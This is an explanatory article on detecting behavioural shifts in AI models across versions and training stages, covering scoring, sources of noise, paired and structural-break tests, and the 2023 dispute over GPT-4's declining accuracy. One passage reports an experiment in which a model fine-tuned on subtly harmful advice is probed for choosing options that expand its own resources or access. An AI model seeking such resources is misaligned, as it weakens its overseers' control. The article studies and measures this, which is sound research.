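# Detecting behavioural discontinuities in AI models across versions and fine-tuning stages

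## What a behavioural discontinuity is and how behaviour is scored

A behavioural discontinuity in an AI model is a marked change in how the model responds at an identifiable point in its history, such as the release of a new version or the boundary between two stages of training. After an update, a chat model may refuse questions it used to answer, agree more readily with users who are wrong, or write answers that are 50% longer. Developers look for such changes so that an update does not undo earlier safety work. Outside companies, researchers and regulators look for them because the model they are using may have changed since they tested it.

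Most of the evidence concerns language models, and it bears on two questions. The first is whether behaviour changed by more than the measurement would vary anyway. The second is which of the things that changed at the same time (training data, architecture, objective or the measuring procedure) caused the shift. A few hundred prompts and long-established statistical methods can often show whether behaviour changed. The cause is much harder to establish, because successive versions normally differ in many ways at once.

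### Versions, checkpoints and training stages

A version is a model as its developer releases or serves it under a name and date. The name alone doesn't reliably identify the model, because providers update models without renaming them, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at one point in training, and most checkpoints never reach users.

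Training proceeds in stages, each with its own data and objective. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually well documented case, since Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. Its stages follow the usual order:

- Pretraining has the model predict text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of it, and leaves it with broad knowledge but little readiness to follow instructions.
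- Midtraining continues on a smaller, chosen mix of 100 billion tokens and strengthens mathematics, code and question answering; a short extension stage then accustoms the model to long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the model imitate example responses, so that it answers in the expected form.
- Preference training, here by direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely, which mostly shifts style and taste, though Ettinger and colleagues report better reasoning from it as well.
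- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model attempt tasks and rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum, so that correct attempts become more frequent.

The effect of a training stage depends on the stages before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on reinforcement learning, describes a model that had to issue search queries before it had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward stayed flat because every query was malformed and failed the format check, and reinforcement can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes.

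Developers usually follow this order, but not always. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence as Olmo 3, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes running reinforcement learning before DPO and adding a final stage of alignment to a written charter. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the midtraining mix to prepare for later stages, so some of what looks like an effect of SFT may start earlier.

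Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide changes that happen between them. In the larger Apertus model, reinforcement learning cut the average response on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens to 253, and a round of DPO then raised it to 495. Comparing the model before and after both stages would show only that responses grew by about a third, not that they first shrank by nearly as much. However, intermediate checkpoints are often missing. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models but could trace the change stage by stage in only three.

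### Behaviour as a score and a distribution

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses numerical scores to define a change in behaviour, and its definition fits most work in the field. A model M receives a prompt x and produces a response y, which usually differs each time because the model samples its words at random. A behaviour score B(x, y) assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1. For refusals, B might be 1 when the response declines and 0 when it complies. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used the output of an automatic toxicity classifier. Scores over many prompts form the model's behaviour distribution. Behaviour has changed between M and a second model M′ if their distributions differ.

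When each response is scored yes or no, the rate of yes scores describes the whole distribution. But two models with the same average on a graded score can still differ in how often they produce extreme responses, so some tests compare whole distributions.

Under this definition, a behaviour distribution depends on the model, the prompts and the scorer together, so a refusal rate applies only to a particular set of prompts and a particular scorer. Behaviour also depends on the model's settings, which can matter more than its weights. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, and tested whether it would decline options that expanded its own resources or access. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it gave the aligned answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a model fine-tuned only on correct advice, a difference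 well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Kaplan therefore treats the model plus everything about how it runs as the unit of comparison.

Averaging over many behaviours can hide changes in individual ones. In a preliminary run over seven dimensions of alignment, the overall score did not change, although two of the dimensions shifted clearly.

### Three meanings of discontinuity

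Writers apply the word, along with "jump" and "break", to findings that need different evidence.

The simplest kind of behavioural discontinuity is a difference between two fixed models. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agrees with users more than doubles from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint and stays high through RLVR. Comparing two checkpoints is enough to find such a difference, but it can't show whether the change was sudden or unusual for the series.

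Identifying a jump beyond the preceding trend requires a series of measurements. *How2Everything* (2026) contains one for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on a benchmark of how-to instructions. Over the second half of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.7 to 10.4, never gaining more than 1.6 points between neighbouring checkpoints. After midtraining, it was 22.3. Midtraining added more points than all of pretraining had, and no reasonable extrapolation of the earlier scores would have predicted the gain. A steady trend can also produce a real difference between versions without a jump. If the refusal rate of a developer's models rises by one percentage point each month, two versions seven months apart will differ by seven points.

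People also call it a discontinuity when behaviour changes rapidly within one training run while the data and objective stay the same. The midtraining jump in OLMo 2 is not evidence of this, because the data changed at the boundary. The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely we can measure the speed of such a change. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained copies of the language model BERT for two million steps and, for five of them, saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps at first and every 100,000 steps later. A change that appears between two of the later checkpoints may have taken all 100,000 steps or only a hundred.

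### Claims about models and claims about recipes

Suppose a new version of a model refuses more often than the old one. A hospital deciding whether to accept the update only needs to compare these two models. A researcher asking whether the new training data makes models refuse more needs to compare recipes, meaning the data, architecture, objective and settings that define a training run. The same recipe can produce different models because each run also depends on a seed, the number that determines its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

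Dietterich (1998) illustrated the distinction with two products in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*. The maker of an instrument that classifies blood cells ships one trained classifier and needs to know how well that classifier performs. The maker of an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships a learning algorithm, which will train a new classifier for each user, and needs to know how well the algorithm performs on average. Sellam and colleagues make the same distinction between an "artifact" and a "procedure".

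To show what evidence a claim about a recipe needs, they also trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly draws separate random samples of seeds and test items, both with replacement, and recomputes the average score each time. The spread of these averages reflects chance variation in both the training run and the test set. If two recipes can start from the same pretrained checkpoint, the method compares them seed by seed, which can remove some noise.

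Testing more prompts does not make up for having too few training runs. With ten thousand prompts, an analyst can measure the difference between two models very precisely, but if each training recipe was run only once, the analyst still can't tell how much a second run would have differed from the first. Retraining experiments show that this variation is much larger for some behaviours than for others. An outside tester of a commercial model has only one run for each version, so the tester can make claims about the versions, but any claim about the recipes behind them is conjecture.

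### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that the two versions have the same behaviour distribution. Richter and colleagues allow a looser one, that the distributions differ by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance, so that trivial changes are not flagged. The false-positive rate is how often a test detects a change when there is none, and analysts conventionally set it at 5%. Power is how often the test detects a change of a given size when there is one. Effect size is the size of the change, such as seven percentage points. It has to be judged separately from statistical significance, because with enough prompts even a trivial difference will be significant.

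Many tests divide the effect by its standard error, the typical amount the estimate would vary across repeated measurements. This ratio is called z, and an absolute value above 1.96 is significant at the conventional 5% level. An analyst who tests twenty unchanged behaviours at that level should expect one false alarm.

The false-positive rate can be checked by comparing a model with itself, because the true difference is then zero. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, putting every probe to each one twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from a 5% false-positive rate. It excluded zero in one case on acceptance of human oversight and in none on harmful requests.

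Power receives less attention, but it determines how large a shift a finding of "no change" can rule out. Kaplan reports the smallest shift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). That was roughly 3 points for the self-interest questions with reasoning on, where answers varied little because the model gave the aligned one about 95% of the time, and between 11 and 23 points for 35 harmful requests. A safety check with so few requests could easily miss a drop of a tenth in refusals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, runs the calculation in reverse to plan a test and finds that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions.

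### Where the noise comes from

A model may give different answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, notes that two test runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging several answers per prompt helps up to a point. In Miller's worked case, where question difficulty varies evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against trying to reduce the variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that governs how randomly the model picks its words, because that changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the variance that remains after unlimited resampling.

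Even without randomness in a model's answers, its score depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. A fresh set of 100 equally good questions would typically move either count by about 5, so a lead of 2 is too small to show that one model is better. Wording and layout also affect scores, though how much depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a case in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points, but in its own analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance.

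The judge, usually another language model, is a third source of variation. Two studies differ on how much it contributes because they measured different things. Messing's safety analysis compared three judges, and differences among them made up 43.8% of the variance, with disagreement over particular items adding another 16.7%. Kaplan, who attributes only 2 to 16% to the scorer, had one classifier label the same 600 replies twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. Kaplan argues that a constant bias cancels when the same judge scores both versions, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. That seems right for an overall leaning towards strictness or leniency, but less so for disputed items, since a new version that produces more borderline refusals will appear to have shifted under one judge and not under another. Cancellation also can't be relied on if the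 judge itself changes between the two measurements.

The serving system, meaning the hardware and software that run the model, also adds variation. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and he does not treat differences of that size as drift when a comparison crosses servers. Messing cites work in which such effects produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points, even at temperature zero. The last source of variation is the training seed, which adds noise only to claims about training recipes, because the seeds of two finished models are already fixed.

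Adding prompts to a test reduces the error from the choice of prompts, but not the error from the choice of judge or server. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included variation from the whole pipeline.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an auditor sends the same 400 prompts to two versions of a model. The old version refuses 60 (15%) and the new one refuses 88 (22%), a rise of 7 percentage points.

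The simplest analysis treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then the square root of (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 400, or 2.7 points, and z is about 2.6. But this throws information away. Both versions saw the same prompts, and a prompt that one of them refuses is likely to be one that the other refuses. The full table of outcomes is as follows:

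| | New version refuses | New version answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Old version answers | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| Total | 88 | 312 | 400 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 52 prompts on which the versions disagree. If nothing had changed, each would be as likely to switch one way as the other. Instead, 40 switched to refusal and 12 switched away, so z is (40 − 12) / √52, or about 3.9. (Dietterich's version of the test includes a small correction for whole-number counts, which lowers this to 3.7.) The gain is typical of paired comparison. In Dietterich's experiments on realistic data, the test that ignores pairing had low power, and McNemar's was the only test he compared that had an acceptable false-positive rate when each algorithm could run just once. He adds that McNemar's test does not measure the randomness of training, so the 3.9 applies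 only to these two versions, not to the training recipes that produced them.

Now suppose the auditor's 400 prompts came from 40 templates with 10 variants each, such as the same request about locks phrased ten ways. If the new version has become more cautious about locks, its responses to many of those ten variants will change together, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent prompts would. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the variance. When all groups have the same size m and the paired differences within a group correlate at ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √3.7, from 1.8 points to 3.5, and z falls from 3.9 to about 2.0.

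The same 28 extra refusals therefore look like strong or borderline evidence depending on how the prompts were produced. Miller found a similar effect on a reading-comprehension test whose questions share passages, where clustered standard errors were three times the naive ones. In the example, the corrected 95% interval for the rise runs from just above 0 to about 14 points, and the design would detect a true 7-point change only about half the time. Writing 20 variants per template instead of 10 would reduce the standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.3, while doubling the number of templates would reduce it to about 2.5 with the same number of queries.

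## Structural-break tests from economics and quality control

McNemar's test compares two fixed models, whereas a structural-break test is used to find a point where the level or slope of a series of scores changes. Statisticians developed structural-break tests for factory output and national economies, where measurements are plentiful and regular, but a developer's releases are usually few and irregularly spaced.

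### The CUSUM chart

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality inspection. Its purpose is to detect a small but lasting shift away from a known normal level as early as possible. The inspector converts each measurement x into a standard score z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the normal level and σ the normal spread, and keeps a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

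The allowance k is usually half the shift the inspector wants to detect, in units of σ. It pulls the total back towards zero while nothing has changed. After an upward shift the excesses accumulate, and the inspector declares a change once the total C passes a threshold h. The inspector uses a mirror-image total to detect downward shifts.

Suppose an auditor sends a fresh sample of 400 prompts every day to a model that normally refuses 15% of them. The daily refusal rate then has a standard deviation (σ) of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. If the true rate rises by that amount, to 16.8%, an auditor who raises an alarm on any day more than 3σ above the normal rate will take about 44 days on average to detect the change. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 10 days. It also produces fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days compared with one every 740.

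These figures hold only if the auditor knows the normal level and spread and each day's error is independent of the last. That is plausible for a deployed model measured daily, but it makes little sense for a series of releases, since developers intend each one to differ from its predecessor. The basic CUSUM also does not account for trends. If refusals rise by the same amount with every release, the total will eventually pass h even without a break in the series.

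### The Chow test for a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, presented a way to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. The test can be used on series that follow a trend or depend on other variables. For model releases, the regression might be a straight line relating refusal rate to release date.

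The analyst picks a date, fits one line to all the releases, and then fits separate lines to those before and after the date. The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the total squared distance between the scores and the fitted line. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_split) / k] / [RSS_split / (n − 2k)]

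Here n is the number of observations and k the number of parameters in each line. If there is no break, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance on both sides, this ratio follows the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

Take an invented developer with 12 releases, six before a change of training data and six after. Each line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The RSS is 40 for the single line and 20 for the two separate lines, so

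F = [(40 − 20) / 2] / [20 / (12 − 4)] = 10 / 2.5 = 4.0

The 5% critical value for 2 and 8 degrees of freedom is 4.46, so the break is not significant at the 5% level, although splitting the series halved the residual error. The result narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.0625, and an RSS of 18.9 after the split would have reached it. With 24 releases, 12 on each side, the same halving would give F = 10 and a p-value of about 0.001.

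The result is also weak evidence that no break occurred. If the 12 releases are evenly spaced, the test has only a 23% chance of detecting a pure jump of twice the usual scatter around the line, and about a 70% chance of detecting one of four times the scatter. The power is low because a single sloped line can partly fit a step. In this design, the slope absorbs about three-quarters of the variation that a jump creates, so the test can detect the jump only from the remaining quarter.

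Someone who wants to test the newest release can't fit a line to one point. Chow's framework covers this case with a forecast test, which fits the line to the earlier releases only and checks whether the new scores fall too far from its prediction:

F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_before) / m] / [RSS_before / (n_before − k)]

where m is the number of new releases. With 11 evenly spaced earlier releases and one new one, the new score has to miss the prediction by about 2.7 times the usual scatter. MathWorks' *chowtest*, the manual page for a software function that runs both tests, warns that the forecast test may have less power when there are enough data for either. In the page's simulated example, with 44 observations before a break and six after, both tests detect the change, but the p-value is 0.018 for the forecast test and 0.007 for the ordinary one.

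The result of either test can depend on which segment a single observation is assigned to. MathWorks applies the ordinary test to 30 years of American food consumption data, with a gap for the Second World War. When the earlier segment ends in 1941, F is 5.54 against a critical value of 3.01. When that segment also includes 1948, the first year after the gap, F drops to 1.29. A preview model that an analyst could reasonably place on either side of a boundary might have the same effect.

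Whether a test finds a break can depend on which other variables are in the regression. When MathWorks relates food consumption to price alone, the effect of price changes significantly after the war (F = 7.39, critical value 4.23). When the regression also includes income, the change in the price effect is no longer significant (F = 0.0001). Similarly, a break in refusals against release date might disappear after the analyst accounts for model size, if the developer started releasing larger models at that date.

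### Searching for an unknown date

The Chow test is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. Someone who plots the series, sees a jump at the eighth release and then tests for a break there has already searched every release by eye. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to make the search explicit by computing the statistic at every candidate date T and keeping the largest:

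sup F = max F(T), for T between 0.15n and 0.85n

The limits leave out dates so close to either end that one of the two lines would rest on very few observations.

The statistic saw little use for three decades because nobody had a proper threshold for it. Standard theory does not apply, since a series without a break has no break date to estimate. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derived the distribution of the maximum in long, stable series and tabulated critical values.

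The threshold must be higher because the maximum is taken over many dates, any of which can produce a large statistic by chance. When an analyst tests one parameter at one known date, the statistic exceeds 3.84 (the square of 1.96) in 5% of series that have no break. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of a long series and applies the same threshold, the false-positive rate rises to roughly 40%. Neighbouring dates divide the series almost identically, so their statistics rise and fall together. This keeps the rate from rising further, and it also means that a correction treating every date as an independent test would be too strict. Andrews's threshold of 8.68 brings the rate back to 5%.

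That figure comes from a corrigendum of the same title, in which Andrews (2003) replaced the critical values for tests of eight parameters. The old values were low enough to give false positives 8.4% of the time instead of 5%. He also recomputed the rest of the table with 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*, calculated the critical values directly and obtained slightly higher ones. The simulated values are probably lower in part because a simulation evaluates the statistic only on a grid of dates and can miss a peak between them.

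| Parameters tested | Known date | Unknown date, Andrews | Unknown date, Anatolyev and Kosenok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 | 8.86 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 | 11.87 |

These are 5% critical values for long series with the 15% limits. They apply to the Wald form of the statistic, which in the simplest case is F multiplied by the number of parameters, so the two-parameter threshold of 11.72 corresponds to an F of 5.86. The F of 4.0 in the 12-release example narrowly missed significance for a date fixed in advance, and it falls well short if the analyst found the date by searching.

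The length of the series matters much more than the difference between 8.68 and 8.86. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides on forecasting, searches for a break in a seven-parameter model of American economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic is 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under the theory for long series. Hansen then uses a bootstrap, which repeats the whole search on at least a thousand artificial series without a break to estimate how often chance alone produces a statistic that large. This raises the p-value to 0.106. Since the standard thresholds can be this inaccurate with about 200 observations, they are not a reliable guide with 12.

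Hansen's bootstrap keeps the explanatory variables fixed at their observed values. This protects against a false break caused by a change in those variables, such as a sudden increase in model size. It requires errors that are uncorrelated over time. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found in *Testing Parameter Stability* that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when the variance is uneven or the explanatory variables change slowly, and they recommend a related method, the wild bootstrap.

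#### Breaks at the end of a series

The search has little power to detect breaks in the last 15% of a series, where a user worried about the latest release most needs it. Hansen describes a separate test, also by Andrews, for these late breaks. It measures how badly the last few observations fit the overall regression and compares that misfit with the misfit of every earlier stretch of the same length. The test doesn't need normally distributed errors, but a short history limits how significant any result can be. If a developer's 12 releases are all equally unpredictable, the newest has a one in twelve chance (about 8%) of fitting worst, so even that result would not be significant at the 5% level.

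#### How precisely a search can date a break

The best-fitting break date, which minimises the residual sum of squares (RSS), can be very uncertain. For Hansen's growth model, it is the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate. An estimated date that coincides with a model release is therefore weak evidence about that release unless the interval is narrow.

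Hansen gets a much clearer result when he runs the same search on the squared errors, which tests for a break in the variance of growth instead. The variance fell from 14.8 to 4.9 around 1983, and the bootstrap p-value rounds to zero. The same approach could detect an update that makes a model's behaviour more erratic without changing its average score, if someone measures the model often enough.

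### Several breaks and change-point search

A long series may contain more than one break. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the theory to any number of them. With m breaks, the series has m + 1 segments, and in segment j the model is

y_t = x_t′β + z_t′δ_j + u_t

The coefficients β are the same in every segment, while δ_j can change at each break. For example, the effect of model size on a score might be constant while the general level shifts. For a given number of breaks m, the estimated break dates minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS) over all possible divisions of the series. To choose m, the analyst tests no breaks against one, then one against two, and continues until another break no longer improves the fit significantly.

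Trying every way to divide a series into segments quickly becomes impractical as the series gets longer. Bai and Perron (2003) describe an algorithm that calculates the fit of each possible segment once and then combines the results, so the computation grows only with the square of the series length, whatever the number of breaks.

The theory assumes that every segment holds a substantial share of the data, so 12 releases allow only a few breaks. If each segment needs at least three releases to fit a line and leave some residual error, there are seven ways to place one break, ten ways to place two and only one way to place three. Three breaks would require estimating eight coefficients from 12 scores.

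Bai and Perron's 1995 working paper suggests comparing estimated break dates with the date of a policy change. For AI models, an analyst could estimate the break date from the data and then check whether it matches a documented change in training. A match is informative only if the analyst named the candidate change beforehand, because developers change something almost every month.

Computer scientists and statisticians have also developed faster searches that don't rely on regression theory. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, review several of them. Many minimise a penalised cost:

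total cost = sum of the misfit within each segment + penalty × number of change points

Binary segmentation finds the single best split, then repeats the search within each half. It is quick, but it can miss a rise that a fall soon cancels, because no single split improves the fit much. PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the division that minimises total misfit plus a penalty for each change, and saves time by discarding candidate dates that can no longer be part of it. In both methods the penalty determines how many changes are reported, but it doesn't directly set the false-positive rate, so an analyst has to calibrate it on series known to be stable.

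Bayesian online change-point detection runs as the data arrive. After each measurement, it updates the probability that the last change happened one step ago, two steps ago and so on, using a prior assumption about how often changes occur. It gives probabilities rather than a yes or no, but with few observations they depend heavily on the prior. All these searches suit the dense series of checkpoints from a single training run better than a list of releases.

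Lukassen and colleagues run ten algorithms on the same series and accept a change point if enough of them, for instance five, place one nearby. This makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one method, but all ten algorithms use the same noisy data, so agreement among five is much weaker evidence than five independent measurements. Their software then has a language model suggest historical events that could explain each date. For a series of AI scores, this step would nearly always produce a plausible event, whether or not it was related to the change.

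### Interrupted time series and placebo dates

When the date of an event is known, researchers often use an interrupted time-series regression, which estimates a jump in level and a change in slope separately. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, use this form:

y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I_t + β₃T_t + ε_t

Here t is the time in months, I_t is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and T_t is the number of months since the event. The coefficient β₁ is the slope before the event, β₂ is the jump in level, and β₃ is the change in slope, so the later slope is β₁ + β₃.

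These are the same two lines as in the two-parameter Chow test, and a joint test that β₂ and β₃ are both zero gives the same F, but this form also shows whether the level or the slope changed. In the 12-release example, however, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 1.9 points, twice that of a simple difference between the averages before and after, because the regression extrapolates both lines to the boundary. Only a jump of more than about 4.3 points would be significant.

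Hubarava and Ineichen applied the method to scientists' writing rather than a model's output. They analysed 638,937 preprints (papers posted before peer review), treating the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event. Use of the word "across" grew much faster after that date in all four collections they studied. "Delve" rose sharply and then fell back, and its estimated change in slope was slightly negative and not significant. A single straight line fitted after the event can't represent a temporary surge. To catch such cases, they also projected the earlier trend into 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the actual values departed from it.

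Errors in successive months tend to be similar, which makes ordinary standard errors too small. If each month's error correlates at 0.5 with the previous month's, the true standard error of a long-run average is about 1.7 times the ordinary one. Hubarava and Ineichen used standard errors that allow for correlation between errors up to six months apart.

An analyst can check whether a regression finds breaks too easily by rerunning it with placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. If these dates also produce "breaks", the method is probably picking up drift that was already under way. Brogly and McElroy (2025) used this check in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines*. They measured 175 features of style in 451 million headlines and links from news sites and looked for lasting changes after the release of ChatGPT and of Microsoft's Copilot. As controls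 they used the dates of earlier models, including DeepMind's Gopher, which could not have written headlines because the public could not use it. Of the features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 had also changed after an earlier model, and only 13 passed the check.

Brogly and McElroy did not correct for correlated errors, which probably explains many of the false breaks. With hundreds of daily averages and uncorrected errors, a regression will find a significant change at almost any date. It is better to compare the sizes of the estimates. Hubarava and Ineichen also found that earlier dates often picked up existing drift, but in 19 of 20 comparisons the change in slope was largest at November 2022. This is good evidence that something changed around then, but not that language models caused it. Hubarava and Ineichen name machine translation and changing editorial habits as other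 possible causes. A comparison series that the event did not affect would help to exclude some of these causes, as in difference-in-differences.

A release history has few placebo dates. With 12 releases and at least three on each side of a break, only seven boundaries are available. If no break occurred at any of them, the boundary of interest would still have the largest estimated break about one time in seven.

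### How model releases break the assumptions

Releases are few and come at irregular intervals, so the analyst has to decide whether to measure a trend per month or per release, and this choice can create a break. A developer who goes from two releases a year to six will probably change the model less each time. The slope per release would then fall at that point, even though the slope per month might not change at all.

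Scores between 0 and 100% can't rise or fall in a straight line forever. Suppose the odds that a model refuses a certain kind of request grow by the same factor, about 2.7, with every release. The refusal rate then goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though the odds grow by a constant factor, and with enough releases a Chow test on the raw percentages would show a break in slope. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), does rise in a straight line here, but it is undefined for scores of exactly 0 or 100%. Sampling noise also shrinks near the limits, which violates the Chow test's assumption of equal variance. With 400 independent prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points at a rate of 50% and 0.7 points at 98%.

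The errors of different releases are also not independent. Models in one family often share a pretrained base, training data and methods, so if one lies above the trend, its relatives probably do too. The design effect used for clustered prompts applies here as well. If 12 releases form three families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, their average is only about as precise as one from five independent models. The problem is worse if the suspected break coincides with a new base model, because all later releases then share any chance deviation from that one pretraining run, and adding more of them doesn't average it out.

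Finally, analysts often choose which models to plot after seeing the scores. Capability trends, for instance, commonly include only models that set a new record, so they can only rise. If 12 equally capable models came out in random order, about three, counting the first, would set a record through measurement error alone. Record-setting models are also more likely than others to have scored high by luck, which violates regression's assumption that errors average zero. One very lucky score can remain the record for several releases and make steady progress look like a plateau followed by a jump. Analysts can avoid this by setting a rule for inclusion before seeing the scores, such as taking every flagship release from a given developer.

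## The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT and faults of measurement

In July 2023, three researchers reported that the accuracy of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% on a set of questions within three months. A drop that large can be detected without a structural-break test. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but most of the reported drop resulted from the choice of questions.

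### Shifts in commercial services before ChatGPT

Lingjiao Chen, the study's first author, had spent several years measuring commercial prediction services, which label photographs, recordings or pieces of text that customers send them. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) compared services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others in 2020 and 2021 and found significant shifts in 12 of 36 cases.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, extended this to 1,761,417 outputs collected between 2020 and 2022, on tasks from recognising spoken commands to finding names in text. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs, improving in some and declining in others. The performance of Google's image service fell by 1% on one dataset and rose by 3.7% on another.

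Changes in accuracy understated how much behaviour had changed. IBM's speech service became 4 points more accurate on a set of spoken digits between 2020 and 2021, but it gave a different answer for 20.6% of the recordings. As many as 8% of the recordings may therefore have gone from right to wrong, offset by a larger number that went from wrong to right. Confidence scores also changed independently of accuracy. Microsoft's confidence scores rose by 31.7% on the same recordings while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. This matters to customers who send only low-confidence cases to a human.

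For these reasons, *Did the Model Change?* recommends estimating the whole confusion matrix, a table showing how often the service returns each possible label for items of each true label. Its algorithm chooses which items to send next and needs up to 90% fewer paid queries than random sampling. The 2023 study at first tested items with only one true label, which make up a single row of the table.

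### The March and June versions of GPT-4

OpenAI let customers query dated copies of its models from March and June 2023, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could put identical prompts to both. The first edition covered four tasks:

| Task and measure | Items | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, correct answers | 500 | 97.6% to 2.4% | 7.4% to 86.8% |
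| Sensitive questions, direct answers | 100 | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Coding problems, output accepted unedited | 50 | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Visual puzzles, exact matches | 467 | up 2 points, to 27.4% | up 2 points, to 12.2% |

The prime-number prompts asked whether a number such as 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's responses averaged 821 characters in March but only about four in June, when it usually wrote just "No".

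Confino (2023) put the fall from 98% to 2% in a Fortune headline, and many ChatGPT users took the study as confirmation that OpenAI had made the model worse. James Zou, one of the study's three authors, was more careful, saying in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to tell whether either model is getting better or worse in general.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

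Soon afterwards, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in an essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The correct answer was always yes, so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%.

They then tested the same four versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 shifted in the opposite direction. On this evidence, none of the four versions could tell primes from composites, and the updates had only changed which answer each model guessed.

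The long answers from March were not much better than guesses either. In one transcript that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, GPT-4 lists the possible divisors of 19997 and writes that none of them divides it, without doing any division. The answer is right, but the model would probably have written the same about a composite number.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had lost points on the coding task for presentation. It wrapped its programs in the markup that chat interfaces use to display code, and the automatic judge could not run them in that form. The judge did run each program against tests, so their further claim that the study never checked whether the code was correct was not quite right. But a program had to be free of the markup and also pass the tests, so a low score couldn't show whether the formatting or the code was at fault.

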